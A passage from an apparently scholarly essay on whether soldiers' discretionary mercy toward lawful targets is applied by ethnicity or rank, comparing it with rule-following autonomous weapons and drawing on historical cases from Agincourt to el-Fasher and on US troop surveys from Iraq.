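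The safeguards on judges' discretion do not carry over to the battlefield. Markel complained that some American judges didn't have to give reasons, could choose from a huge range of sentences, had almost no rules to guide them, and faced no meaningful review. This describes a soldier with an enemy in his sights better than any judge. Hessick, who defends judicial discretion, agrees with Markel that judges should have to explain their sentences and answer to a higher court. A soldier seldom explains why he didn't hold fire, and no higher court can help the man he shot. The target usually can't plead for mercy either, because he doesn't know that anyone is considering it. People who defend discretion in sentencing because other judges can correct its abuse would need a different argument to defend it on the battlefield.

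Perry thinks mercy is free in the way that arbitrary power is, whereas most philosophers say it is free because justice or the law doesn't require it. If he is right, a person at a soldier's mercy might resent his position, whatever the soldier decides. But the man who is spared has that grievance as much as the man who is killed, so it can't be about unequal treatment. A policy of killing them both would remove it only in the sense that neither would depend on the soldier's goodwill any longer.

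### Comparative and non-comparative justice

In a 1974 article, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished non-comparative from comparative injustice. Hanging an innocent man is a non-comparative injustice because it is unjust however other people are treated, and hanging a second innocent man wouldn't make it fairer. Paying a woman less than a man for the same work is a comparative injustice. Her salary might be good in itself, and it is unjust only because he is paid more.

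Hurka (2014), in *Desert*, reports a related contrast from Samuel Scheffler, who argues that what a person deserves depends only on facts about him, whereas a fair share of resources also depends on facts about other people. Scheffler treats criminal punishment as a matter of desert. But a sentence can be unjust in Feinberg's comparative sense even when the offender deserves it. If a black burglar gets the five years he deserves and white burglars routinely get two for the same crime, he can still legitimately complain that he was punished more harshly than they were.

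Steps one to three of the soldier's defence show that the man he killed has no non-comparative complaint. But the man may still have a comparative one, because a comparative complaint doesn't require a right to the thing itself. The woman at the desk, for example, can have a comparative complaint about her salary even if she has no right to any particular salary.

However, not every difference in treatment is unjust. Suppose members of group A happen to face a merciful platoon and members of group B a harsh one, and neither platoon knows or cares which group it is fighting. Many more members of A will survive. The members of B have been unlucky, like soldiers whose army sent them to a worse part of the front, but nobody has discriminated against them.

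Mercy that depends on mood is harder to defend. Suppose a sniper spares a man on Monday because a cheerful letter has put him in a good mood, and shoots another on Tuesday because no such letter came. There was no good reason for the second man to die when the first lived. If the sniper could have spared only one of them, choosing at random would have been fair, but he could have spared both. The second man's real complaint is that the sniper killed him without much reason, and he would have the same complaint if there had been no man on Monday. That complaint is an argument for more mercy, but a very weak objection to the mercy the sniper did show.

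### Why ethnicity makes a difference

Suppose a strong swimmer is on a beach where the current is so dangerous that nobody has a duty to rescue a stranger. He often goes in anyway, but only if the person drowning is white. He is brave, and the people he rescues have good reason to thank him. Yet when he lets a black man drown, he does something worse than a man who is too frightened to swim. His rescues show that he thinks a human life is worth the risk, so his refusal shows that he values this man's life less than others.

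A soldier who spares enemies from one ethnic group and shoots similar men from another can't say that sparing the second group was too dangerous, because he accepted the same danger for the first. Zając's point that nobody owes an enemy the right thoughts is a good defence of a soldier who despises the second group yet treats everyone alike, but not of one who kills a man because of that contempt.

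Skerker and colleagues mention a principle from the philosopher Thomas Nagel that supports the same conclusion. On their reading, an attacker respects his target when his violence responds to something the target chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and not to the target's ethnicity. A lawful target in group B did become a combatant, so his ethnicity didn't make it permissible to kill him. But it does explain why he was killed when an otherwise identical man in group A was spared.

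Their model of soldiers giving up rights to one another could also support this conclusion, although they don't use it that way. Soldiers have a reason to accept that opponents may kill them, because the permission lets both sides protect their people. They have no such reason to accept that an opponent may choose whom to spare by ethnicity, because that protects nobody. But Skerker and colleagues say the permission depends on whether a soldier is capable of acting for moral reasons, not on whether he does. A bigot normally is, so the killing itself probably remains permissible on their account, and the wrong lies in how the soldier chose his victim.

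A defender of mercy can't avoid the problem of unequal mercy by denying that favouritism is mercy. Tasioulas says leniency counts as mercy only if it comes from concern for the person's plight, which excludes favours to friends and the powerful. Perry says a merciful person must overcome a motive to be harsh, and a soldier who never wanted to shoot his ethnic kin had no such motive to overcome. These may be good accounts of the virtue, but the defender wants soldiers to keep their discretion, and they can use it out of favouritism as well as pity.

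Selective mercy can also harm people who were never targeted. Tasioulas describes the historian Douglas Hay's account of eighteenth-century England, in which the propertied class made every form of theft a capital offence and then pardoned some of the condemned. According to Hay, the pardons reminded everyone who was in charge and kept brutal laws from provoking revolt. An army that regularly spared one ethnic group could similarly show a whole population whose lives its soldiers thought worth saving.

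### The ban on adverse distinction

IHL prohibits "adverse distinction", meaning worse treatment on grounds such as race, religion or nationality. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 applies this ban to the care of wounded and sick soldiers in the power of a party to the conflict. The Third Convention applies it to prisoners of war, although captors may take account of rank, sex, age and health. Article 3, common to all four Conventions, applies it in civil wars to people taking no active part in the fighting, including those who have laid down their arms. Article 75 of the First Additional Protocol of 1977 extends it to others in a party's power.

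All these provisions concern people whom the law already protects. A soldier who accepts the surrender of men in group A but shoots men in group B who have their hands up violates the ban. The shooting is also a war crime, and would be just as serious without an ethnic motive. A medic who leaves the wounded of group B until last violates the ban too. But none of the provisions requires a soldier who spares some lawful targets to ignore ethnicity when choosing whom to spare.

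Someone might find a broader rule in the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, which forbids adverse distinction "in the application of" IHL. The rules on attack are part of IHL, so perhaps soldiers must apply those evenly as well. This would clearly matter for civilians. A commander couldn't take fewer precautions in a village because of its inhabitants' religion. It is much less clear that it helps a combatant whom the soldiers may attack at any time. IHL gives him no protection from being shot, so a soldier who shoots him hasn't applied any protection unequally. The study also places the rule among its guarantees for civilians and people who are *hors de combat*. The narrow reading therefore seems better, and it means that ethnic selection among lawful targets can be wrong without violating this ban. (It could still be evidence of a graver crime if it formed part of a plan to destroy the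 group.)

An army could forbid such selection in its own orders, but it would have trouble enforcing them. If superiors punish the sergeant for sparing stragglers who speak his language, he will probably stop sparing anyone. They can't easily punish him for shooting the other stragglers, who were lawful targets. The sensible course is to replace him at the checkpoint with someone who doesn't hate the minority.

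### Two hundred combatants

Suppose soldiers face 200 enemy combatants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. All are lawful targets, and killing any of them would weaken the enemy a little, but the soldiers could spare them all without putting anyone at serious risk. The soldiers spare 40 from A and only 10 from B, because they despise B. The table compares this with three rules that a weapon might follow instead.

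| | Spared in A | Spared in B | Total spared | Total killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 40 | 10 | 50 | 150 |
| Rule sparing none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Rule sparing 20 of each | 20 | 20 | 40 | 160 |
| Rule sparing 30 of each | 30 | 30 | 60 | 140 |

A member of A has a 40% chance of surviving an encounter with the soldiers and a member of B has a 10% chance. If the soldiers had treated the 100 members of B as they treated A, another 30 men would have lived. Nobody can say which 30, but all 100 faced worse odds because of their ethnicity, including the ten who survived. So members of B have a complaint of discrimination even if they can't show that equal treatment would have saved them.

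The rule that spares none treats the groups equally by killing 50 more people, ten of them from B. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Derek Parfit made it a famous objection to the idea that equality is good in itself. If equality is good in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in at least one way, even though it would help nobody. Some egalitarians accept this, but add that the improvement is far too small to justify the blinding. They could say the same about the rule that spares none. Using a weapon that spares nobody removes the insult to group B, but a member of B who wants to stay alive should still prefer the soldiers who despise him, because they would spare ten people from his group.

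The rule that spares 20 of each isn't levelling down, because it doubles the number of survivors in B. But it also halves the number in A, so ten more people die overall. Anyone who prefers the rule to the soldiers has to think that ending the discrimination is worth those ten deaths, or that saving a member of B matters more than twice as much as saving a member of A. The second view is hard to defend without discriminating as the soldiers did, only in favour of B. The first is more reasonable than it may sound, because societies do accept some losses to stop officials from discriminating, but ten lives out of 200 is a very large loss.

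Sparing 30 of each group is fairer and saves more lives. Someone who didn't know which group he belonged to would have a 30% chance of surviving under this rule, compared with an average of 25% if the soldiers decided. But ten fewer members of A would survive, and the men who died because of the change would have done nothing to cause the soldiers' prejudice. There could be more than ten of them, because the rule may not spare the same members of A that the soldiers would have spared. The rule wouldn't violate their right to mercy, because they had no such right. The lack of that right excused the soldiers for killing members of B, and it also excuses an army for adopting a rule under which more members of A die. Supporters of the rule still have to weigh those deaths against the 20 extra survivors in B.

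Any rule that spares more than 25 of each group saves more people than the soldiers do, but it has to spare at least 40 of each to ensure that neither group has fewer survivors than it would with the soldiers. An army can't choose among these rules on grounds of equality alone, because sparing zero, 20 or 100 of each group would treat the groups equally. Markel's work illustrates this. In 2003 Governor George Ryan of Illinois cleared the state's death row, commuting 164 sentences to life without parole and three to forty years. *State, Be Not Proud* (Markel 2005) defended the decision, a year after Markel had argued against mercy for individual offenders. The two positions are consistent, because someone who objects to unequal leniency can accept leniency for practically everyone.

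Skerker and colleagues would object to the comparison if machines applied the rules. They argue that soldiers can give up their right not to be targeted only to someone who can appreciate the value of a human life. A machine can't, so on their view whoever deploys it wrongs every person it kills, however even-handed the rule. They don't say whether this objection outweighs the good that such weapons might do. The objection would have to be very strong to do so in this example, where the alternative is soldiers who kill ten more people and choose them partly by ethnicity. And if the imagined agreement is meant to benefit soldiers on both sides, it is odd that they should have to refuse terms under which more of them would live.

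Suppose that, as in the mixed design, the rule spares 30 men from each group and a person can stop further attacks. If he shares the soldiers' prejudice and spares ten more men, all from A, the totals become 40 from A and 30 from B. He wrongs the members of B he passed over. But taking away his power to stop attacks would kill ten men and save nobody in B, so it would be better to give that power to someone who will use it for both groups.

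The charge of discrimination therefore holds against soldiers who choose by ethnicity and against an army that knowingly leaves them in place. It doesn't follow that the soldiers should have shown less mercy to A, or that a machine should replace them. A member of B has a reason to prefer the machine if its rule would spare more than ten of his group. He has much less to complain of if mercy merely varies with a soldier's mood, because a member of A could have had the same bad luck.

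## Who has been spared: the evidence on ethnicity and rank

Whether soldiers choose whom to spare by ethnicity or rank is a historical question. The ideal evidence would come from one force that faced two groups in the same place on the same day and could have killed or spared members of either. A few cases come close, but nearly all involve prisoners, wounded men or people trying to surrender. Law or custom already protected these victims, so their killers broke a duty rather than merely withholding mercy. The cases are therefore limited evidence of how soldiers treat lawful targets.

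### Ransom and the killing at Agincourt

A medieval soldier who captured a nobleman could sell him back to his family or lord, but a common foot soldier was worth little to anybody. In an interview excerpted in Tea at Trianon's *Medieval Prisoners of War* (2020), the historian Rémy Ambühl explains that the ransom rules of the Hundred Years War protected the captor's economic interests, not the captive's wellbeing.

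The ransoms were large. Medieval Soldier's *Agincourt prisoners*, a list of French captives and the men who took them, records that two English esquires paid the king more than £42 as his portion for three prisoners. An English archer on the campaign earned sixpence a day, so the king's portion alone was worth over four years of his pay. Eleven years after the battle, the duke of Brabant was still helping one of the three prisoners with his ransom.

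After winning at Agincourt in October 1415, Henry V ordered his men to kill their many prisoners when it seemed that the remaining French troops might attack again. According to Osprey Publishing's *Agincourt 600 The Killing of the Prisoners*, he exempted only the most prominent, such as the dukes of Orléans and Bourbon. His knights and men-at-arms thought it ignoble to kill defenceless men, and would also have lost ransom money, so a squire and 200 archers did it. King, a historian who has studied how common such massacres were, notes that scholars have usually taken chivalry and the laws of war to forbid them.

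Henry's order is clear evidence of selection by rank, but nobody can say how much difference rank made overall. We know the names of dukes who survived, but we can't compare their chances with a crossbowman's, because the heralds at Agincourt counted only the noble dead and noble prisoners (Taylor, 2019, *La maleureuse bataille*), and chroniclers' estimates of the total French dead vary widely. Most of the dead were buried in trenches near the battlefield, and the burial site's location is now unknown.

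Ransom discriminated by wealth, but it was not arbitrary or, for a rich man, especially unreliable. It also required no pity, so the sparing of counts for money does not show whether captors' compassion favoured them too. *Prisoners of War and English Kings* (2022) describes an older case in which a man named William let a captured count go because King Henry I would have imprisoned him for years or done something worse. William had little to gain, since he then went into exile with the count to escape the king's anger. The chronicler Orderic Vitalis says he acted "out of human compassion" for a man of such great valour. If Orderic is right, William felt real pity, but he felt it for a famous warrior. He might not have done the same for an archer, and if he had, Orderic might not have heard of it.

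### Fort Pillow

On 12 April 1864, Confederate troops under Nathan Bedford Forrest stormed Fort Pillow in Tennessee, where black artillerymen and white Tennesseans were fighting for the Union. Both groups faced the same attackers, so this is one of the best comparisons available. American Heritage counts 585 Union soldiers in the fort, 269 of them black, and at least 277 dead. The death rate was 64% for black soldiers and 31% for white ones. (*From Civil War Fort to State Park* puts the black rate at 63%.) At the white rate, about 83 black soldiers would have died instead of about 172.

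Some of those extra deaths may have happened in lawful combat. American Battlefield Trust's *The Most Terrible Ordeal of My Life* describes conventional fighting followed by brutality, and the death rates cover both stages. Black artillerymen may have held a more exposed position, or fought on longer because they expected worse treatment as prisoners. But eyewitness accounts make it hard to believe that such differences explain most of the gap. One witness watched a Confederate shoot a black man in the head as he lay on the ground, then stab him and beat him with a carbine. Another, whom Bunk quotes, saw Confederates shoot three teenagers who had escaped from slavery and were begging for their lives.

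The white death rate of 31% is a poor baseline because the attackers also hated the white Tennesseans, whom they regarded as turncoats, and probably killed some of them for political reasons. According to American Heritage, no other battle of the war matched the garrison's overall death rate of 48%. The treatment of the black soldiers would look even worse compared with that of Union soldiers who surrendered elsewhere.

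### Black French soldiers in 1940

France sent tens of thousands of West African soldiers against the German invasion of May and June 1940. Scheck (2005), in *They Are Just Savages*, found that German troops treated white French prisoners as the 1929 Geneva Convention required, with some notable exceptions, but massacred black prisoners. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Captured French-African Soldiers (1940)*, German soldiers routinely separated Africans from white prisoners, and shot some of the Africans or killed them with grenades.

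Tirailleurs Africains (2009) gives Scheck's estimate of the number of victims as 1,500 to 3,000, while a review of his book *Hitler's African Victims* says that he documents at least 3,000 murders. The review adds that about 40,000 Africans fought the Germans and that 17,000 of them died or went missing, so the true number may be higher. Murdered prisoners whose bodies nobody identified would have been counted as missing. On these figures, the Germans murdered about 4% to 8% of the Africans who fought them, or more if many of the missing were victims.

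This is better evidence of discrimination than a single battle could provide, because it covers a whole campaign in which one army captured both groups. But without a count of the white French prisoners whom the Germans murdered, nobody can say whether a black prisoner was ten times or a hundred times as likely to be murdered as a white one.

Scheck also found that the Germans treated black prisoners inconsistently. According to the summary of his book, abuses often followed particular combat situations, and a propaganda campaign that Hitler had approved revived old images of black soldiers as savages who mutilated their enemies. Whether a black soldier was spared therefore depended not only on his race but also on what had happened in the fighting before his capture, which involved a good deal of luck.

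### The Pacific and western Europe

During the Second World War, the same American army fought Germans and Japanese. More than 2.8 million German soldiers surrendered on the western front between D-Day and the end of April 1945. Most estimates put the number of Japanese who surrendered to the Allies before the war ended at 35,000 to 50,000, excluding those the Soviet army captured. The historian John Dower's 1986 book describes the Pacific war as a race war and draws on songs, slogans, propaganda, secret documents and Hollywood films to show how each side saw the other. Allied soldiers often refused to take Japanese prisoners and killed men who tried to surrender.

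Race is only one explanation for the difference in numbers. The Japanese army taught its men to die rather than surrender, and far fewer of them tried to surrender. Many who might have done so believed the Allies would kill them. In a 2004 article, the historian Niall Ferguson argued that soldiers surrender when they think they will survive it, so killing prisoners makes the remaining enemies fight harder. He used the term "captor's dilemma" for the opposing soldier's choice of whether to accept a surrender.

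Dollery and Parsons (2007), in *Niall Ferguson's Political Economy Approach to Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing*, explain how a soldier's incentives to accept a surrender differ from his army's. The soldier runs the risk that the surrender is a trick, and his unit loses the men who have to guard the prisoner. The benefits, which include information, labour and an example that encourages other enemies to give up, go mostly to the army as a whole. Economists call this an agency problem, because the person who decides bears risks and burdens that his employer doesn't.

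Taking prisoners in the Pacific was risky, because some Japanese soldiers pretended to surrender and led Allied troops into ambushes, and some wounded men set off grenades when medics came to help. An American who shot a surrendering Japanese soldier might have been racist, wanted revenge for murdered comrades, or believed that Japanese surrenders were too dangerous to accept. In each case he shot a man because of the group the man belonged to. But a belief about danger is easier to change than hatred, because it should weaken when soldiers see surrenders go well. American soldiers who had watched Japanese troops surrender were more willing to take prisoners.

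Dollery and Parsons accept that few Japanese surrendered but doubt Ferguson's explanation. They say even determined American efforts to encourage surrender had little success until the emperor announced Japan's defeat, and they conclude that his thesis fully fits only the war between Germany and the Soviet Union. Okinawa is a partial exception, because 11,250 Japanese, about 12% of the defenders, surrendered there between April and July 1945, before the announcement, though nearly a third of them were unarmed labourers.

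Ferguson's best-known figures are that 1.19% of American prisoners died in German camps and 33% in Japanese ones, according to NZ Soldier Art in the Pacific War's *Japan’s Conduct in the War in the Pacific*. These figures compare how the same kind of prisoner fared under two captors, but measuring favouritism requires comparing two kinds of prisoner under one captor, as in France.

### El-Fasher

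The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, took the city of el-Fasher in Darfur in late October 2025 after an 18-month siege. The UN Human Rights Council's *Sudan* (2026) presents the findings of a UN fact-finding mission that interviewed 320 witnesses and victims from the area and verified 25 videos. Mishra (2026) reports in *Sudan* that the mission found "hallmarks of genocide" against two non-Arab peoples, the Zaghawa and the Fur.

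RSF fighters often asked people which tribe they belonged to. At the city's university, fighters inspecting bodies found a man alive and asked him his tribe. When he said he was Zaghawa, they tied him to a vehicle and dragged him until he lost consciousness. Women who said they were Arab, or who looked Arab to the fighters, escaped rape. One Zaghawa woman who spoke the dialect and had light skin avoided rape by pretending to be Arab.

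The RSF also revived ransom, but set the price by ethnicity instead of rank. Captors telephoned families and demanded as much as 25 million Sudanese pounds. Survivors said Zaghawa families had to pay the most, followed by Fur and then Masalit. Most captives went free once somebody had paid, but some captors took the money and kept the prisoner. Captors killed or kept holding those whose families didn't pay.

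Most of the victims were civilians. The mission also reports that the RSF killed soldiers who were trying to surrender or were already *hors de combat*, and says that any fighters among the men the RSF chased and killed outside the city had the same legal protection. At the university, RSF men shouted for soldiers to come out and immediately killed those who did. Being a soldier could therefore be as deadly as being Zaghawa, and many people were both, because much of the defending forces' leadership was Zaghawa.

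Many people gave detailed testimony about sorting by ethnicity. The testimony doesn't provide rates, which would be hard to establish because most of the city's inhabitants were non-Arab and the RSF didn't cooperate with the mission. It also doesn't show how RSF fighters treated Arab soldiers of the Sudanese army caught in the same position as Zaghawa soldiers. That comparison would be the closest test of selective sparing between combatants.

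### Whose pain moves people

Experiments can control the circumstances, but they can't give people a real enemy to spare. In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm* (2017), Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe studied Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' to refugees and Greeks' to Germans. They measured people's empathy for their own group and for the other group, and their willingness to help the other group or let it come to harm. In all three samples, people with more empathy for the other group were more willing to help it and less willing to let it come to harm, while those with more empathy for their own group were less willing to help and more willing to allow harm. This held even after the researchers allowed for how empathetic each person was in general. A soldier with strong empathy for his comrades may therefore have less mercy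 for the enemy.

For *Identity and Emergency Intervention* (2005), Mark Levine and colleagues had a runner fall and clutch his ankle in front of Manchester United supporters. When he wore a United shirt, 92% of them helped him, compared with 30% when he wore the shirt of Liverpool, a rival club, and 33% when he wore a plain shirt. In a second experiment, the researchers first got United supporters to think of themselves as football fans in general. This time 80% helped a man in a United shirt and 70% helped a man in a Liverpool shirt, but only 22% helped a man in a plain one.

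Only about a dozen supporters walked past each shirt, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference of about 60 points in the first experiment is very large. The supporters seem to have favoured their own side more than they punished their rivals, since the Liverpool fan was helped about as often as a stranger. In most wars nearly every enemy is an outsider, which would make mercy rare without making it selective. Mercy is likely to become selective when some enemies share a language, religion or ethnicity with the men shooting at them, as in a civil war. The second experiment suggests that people can change whom they count as an insider fairly quickly, though it is easier to feel kinship with a rival football fan than with an enemy who has just been shelling you.

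### From prisoners to lawful targets

A critic of mercy can use the evidence about prisoners in an argument about lawful targets:

1. The law forbids killing prisoners, and armies sometimes punish soldiers who do it.
2. Some soldiers kill prisoners from groups they despise anyway.
3. No law requires a soldier to spare a lawful target, and nobody asks him why he fired.
4. So soldiers will be at least as selective when sparing is optional.

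This is plausible, because we would expect prejudice to have more influence where there are fewer rules, but the soldiers who murder prisoners may not be the ones who show mercy. Suppose 20 of a force's 100 soldiers hate group B. Everyone accepts surrenders from group A, but the 20 shoot anyone from B who tries to surrender. Suppose also that only ten of the 100 ever spare a lawful target, and that every enemy is equally likely to meet any of the soldiers. For someone from B, the chance of meeting a soldier who will show mercy then depends on how many of those ten are among the 20.

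| The ten merciful soldiers | Chance for a man in A | Chance for a man in B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten who don't hate B, and spare either group | 10% | 10% |
| Eight who don't hate B, and two who do and spare only A | 10% | 8% |
| Ten who obey the law on surrender but feel pity only for A | 10% | 0% |

The record of murdered prisoners would be the same in all three rows. In the first, the force discriminates severely in its treatment of prisoners but not at all in its mercy. In the last, its mercy is far more selective than its treatment of prisoners. The fourth step of the argument therefore doesn't follow, although it may well be true of a particular army. If most of a force takes part in massacring one group, as at el-Fasher, few of its soldiers are left who might spare that group's fighters.

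A soldier's ability to discriminate also depends on distance. A captor can hear a prisoner's accent, look at his face or ask about his tribe, but a rifleman watching someone 300 metres away may see only a uniform and a helmet. He can't favour his own ethnic group if he doesn't know who belongs to it. Skin colour can be seen from further away than a dialect can be heard, so the Germans in France could have singled people out at a greater distance than the RSF often could. In other wars a soldier's prejudice might have had no effect until the enemy was close.

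Direct evidence about mercy is scarce because an unfired shot usually leaves no record. Massacres leave bodies and sometimes lead to trials, and armies register the enemies they capture. But the man washing in the stream doesn't know that anyone aimed at him, and the soldier who spared him has reasons to keep quiet, since his comrades may resent it and his army may punish him for failing to engage the enemy. The stories that survive tend to involve important people or remarkable circumstances, such as Grant at the bridge or the German pilot who escorted a crippled bomber, and they come disproportionately from people who wrote memoirs or had chroniclers. A tally of spared enemies by ethnicity or rank based on these stories would mostly reflect whose stories were preserved.

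The trenches of the First World War are a partial exception, because whole units held their fire and many men knew about it. Dollery and Parsons describe the political scientist Robert Axelrod's explanation of this "live-and-let-live" system. In his model, two units score 3 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both shoot. If only one shoots, it scores 5 and the other 0. Two units that meet once will both shoot, since each scores more by shooting whatever the other does. Units that face each other every day can do better by holding back, because anyone who shoots today can expect retaliation tomorrow. The men spared were lawful targets, though their enemies spared them mainly out of self-interest. On Axelrod's account, whether a soldier lived depended on how long the two units would face each other, and his ethnicity need not have mattered.

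Even here there are signs of favouritism. British troops generally disliked Prussians and thought better of Saxons, and the Christmas truce of 1914 was most successful where British units faced Saxon regiments. But the Saxons seem to have started the conversations, so the British may have been responding to what the men opposite did and not only to where they came from. This is probably the closest thing to direct evidence that optional sparing favoured one group over another, and both groups were German.

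### Feelings and orders

Since a machine could carry out a discriminatory policy too, these cases favour machines only where the prejudice was the soldiers' own.

At Agincourt, King Henry ordered his men to kill the prisoners and specified whom to spare. The knights, who had the most personal discretion, refused to take part. Carrying out the order did not require anger, and a weapon that could recognise a duke's coat of arms could have done it.

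Historians disagree about whether Forrest ordered the killing at Fort Pillow. The American Battlefield Trust says that he did not order his men to wipe out the garrison but lost control of them, and could have done more to save lives. Bunk quotes a letter home from a Confederate soldier, horrified by the killing, who wrote that Forrest had ordered black men "shot down like dogs". Forrest reported afterwards that he hoped the result would show that black soldiers could not cope with Southerners. The killing was policy if Forrest ordered it, but if he only failed to stop it, the policy was to let his men do as they liked, and they chose to kill black soldiers at twice the rate of white ones.

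The inconsistency that Scheck found in France suggests that German units had a lot of freedom in how they treated black prisoners, since a general order to kill them all should have produced more uniform results. But the propaganda had official approval, so the government was partly responsible for the hatred that individual soldiers acted on.

The American army in the Pacific is the clearest example of soldiers' feelings working against policy. Washington and its senior commanders wanted troops to follow the international rules on prisoners, but many men at the front refused. From May 1944, commanders backed training that stressed how much intelligence prisoners could provide and why soldiers should honour the leaflets promising safe surrender. The number of prisoners rose, though many killings continued. A weapon that reliably recognised surrender and followed its orders would have helped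 most in this case, because the orders were better than the soldiers' conduct. The training also shows that an army can reduce this kind of selective mercy without replacing its soldiers.

In El-Fasher, by contrast, the UN mission concluded that the RSF acted under a plan or policy, and survivors identified commanders who gave orders to kill. The group's leader did not tell his forces to spare civilians and prisoners until 29 October, after they had taken most of the city and widespread killing had already taken place. Individual feeling sometimes helped the victims. At the university, a commander known as Abu Lulu went from room to room shooting people until other RSF men stopped him, by which time hundreds were dead. Although those men intervened late, a weapon following his orders would not have stopped him.

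The RSF could have used autonomous weapons to target non-Arab people in el-Fasher, even though the weapons wouldn't have hated the Zaghawa. RSF fighters concentrated on neighbourhoods where mostly non-Arab people lived, and a commander could direct a weapon to the same areas. The weapon wouldn't have needed to ask anyone's tribe, which it could have done only if somebody had built it to.

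## Whether soldiers' restraint can be counted on

A soldier who treats every ethnic group alike may still be unreliable in showing mercy. He might, for example, show it regularly until a friend is killed and then never again. Nobody has measured how often soldiers show mercy or how consistently they do so when angry or afraid. The available figures cover related behaviour, mainly how troops treat civilians and how many soldiers fire their weapons in battle.

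### What American troops in Iraq reported

The best-known figures on conduct come from a US Army survey usually called MHAT IV. Between 28 August and 3 October 2006, the army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006) collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. It was the team's fourth survey of troops' mental health and the first to include questions about ethics. Respondents reported whether they had done certain things, such as hitting or kicking a non-combatant when it was not necessary, and how far they agreed with statements about torture or about reporting a comrade.

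The U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* reports that about 10% of the troops surveyed admitted mistreating non-combatants or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and more than a third of each group would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life.

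*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives separate figures for soldiers. Of these, 37% reported insulting or cursing non-combatants, 13% damaging property unnecessarily and 6% hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. These figures are hard to reconcile with the army's 10%, which could be right only if hardly any Marines admitted damaging property. By either set of figures, most troops reported no physical mistreatment.

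Soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants, according to the main survey findings listed in Duck of Minerva's *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?* (2017). Troops who had lost a member of their team also committed more violations.

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, uses the survey as evidence that soldiers fall well short of the law and that robots might do better. Duck of Minerva replies that, in the same survey, about 90% of the troops did not report mistreating anyone, even though they were fighting insurgents who hid among civilians, during one of the deadliest periods for American ground forces in decades.

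Some of this reversal is a mistake. The article concludes that 53% of troops agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, but 47% agreed, and 53% is the share who did not. It also counts everyone who didn't endorse torture as an opponent of it, although some of them may have had no opinion. Its point about conduct is sounder, and so is its objection that surveys of misconduct don't record what soldiers chose not to do.

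Arkin and his critics can read the 10% figure so differently because it is a terrible record compared with that of a machine that never broke the law, but a fairly good one compared with the popular picture of brutal soldiers. The survey can't show which comparison is right, since it contains no information about machines.

Even if most soldiers show restraint, civilians may not be able to count on it. Suppose one soldier in ten mistreats somebody during a deployment, and that these soldiers are spread at random through the army. About 61% of nine-man squads would then include at least one of them. A villager can't choose which member of the squad searches his house, so the good behaviour of the others may not reassure him much. In practice misconduct probably clusters in bad units, so more squads would have no such soldiers and some would have several.

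A survey like this has other limits. People may lie even when they are anonymous, and a soldier who kicks a man may have persuaded himself that it was necessary. The headline figures count people, so a soldier who mistreated someone once counts the same as one who did so every week. Because the team questioned everyone only once, it couldn't tell whether anger led to mistreatment or the same bad fights caused both.

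The more serious limit for this debate is that the questions were about non-combatants. Mistreatment of non-combatants, like the killing of prisoners, is only indirect evidence of how soldiers treat lawful targets. But anger that makes soldiers neglect a duty probably makes them less merciful too.

The army repeated the survey in 2007 with 2,195 soldiers and got nearly the same answers. Warner and colleagues report that 34% had insulted non-combatants, 14% had damaged property and 6% had hit or kicked someone. The conduct of the whole force was therefore quite predictable from one year to the next, even though nobody meeting a particular soldier could predict how he would behave.

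### How many soldiers shoot

Sceptics about mercy also rely on a figure from actual combat, Heller's claim that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill when the law allows it. His footnote contains only the weaker claim that 90% of soldiers in the Vietnam War shot at the enemy. Shooting at the enemy is not the same as killing him, and the footnote doesn't cover whether each soldier fired whenever he lawfully could.

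Heller cites *Responsibility for military robots* (Lokhorst and van den Hoven, 2012) for the Vietnam figure. It is a chapter on robot ethics by two philosophers of technology at Delft, not a study of the war. A very similar figure, 90 to 95%, was already famous from *On Killing*, a 1995 book by Dave Grossman, a psychologist and former US Army Ranger. Grossman believed that most people have a powerful resistance to killing, and that armies learned to train it out of their recruits after the Second World War.

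Grossman started from the work of the army historian S.L.A. Marshall, who interviewed American troops after battles in Europe and the Pacific. Marshall claimed that only 15 to 20% of riflemen had been able or willing to fire. If Marshall and Grossman are both right, the typical American infantryman went from almost never shooting to almost always shooting in about 25 years.

Marshall's figure is very doubtful. The historian Roger Spiller called it an invention. None of Marshall's assistants could remember him asking the men whether they had fired, and his surviving notebooks show no sign of the counting the figure required. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, compares Marshall's claim with Canadian experience and argues that it is premature to apply it to soldiers Marshall didn't study.

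Sharkey (2012), in *Killing Made Easy*, accepts that the percentages may be wrong but thinks that other battles support the general idea that many soldiers are unwilling to kill. Several of his examples come from the military historian Richard Holmes:

- At Wissembourg in 1870, French troops fired 48,000 rounds at Germans advancing over open fields and hit 404 of them, or about one hit for every 119 rounds.
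- British soldiers surrounded by Zulus fired at point-blank range and hit someone with only one round in 13.
- In the First World War, a Lieutenant Roupell walked along his trench hitting his men on the backside with his sword and telling them to fire low, because they were shooting into the air.

Sharkey adds Grossman's example of Gettysburg, where 90% of the 27,574 muskets collected after the battle were still loaded, one of them with 23 charges.

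Roupell's men are the best evidence that soldiers missed on purpose, since their officer could see where they were aiming, though a soldier keeping his head down would also point his rifle upwards. The hit rates are much weaker evidence, because frightened men shoot badly, and smoke and distance make their aim worse. A loaded musket on the ground may have belonged to someone who was shot just before he could fire. The owner of the musket with 23 charges may have been too panicked to notice that it wasn't going off, and a man who wanted to spare the enemy had no need to keep loading.

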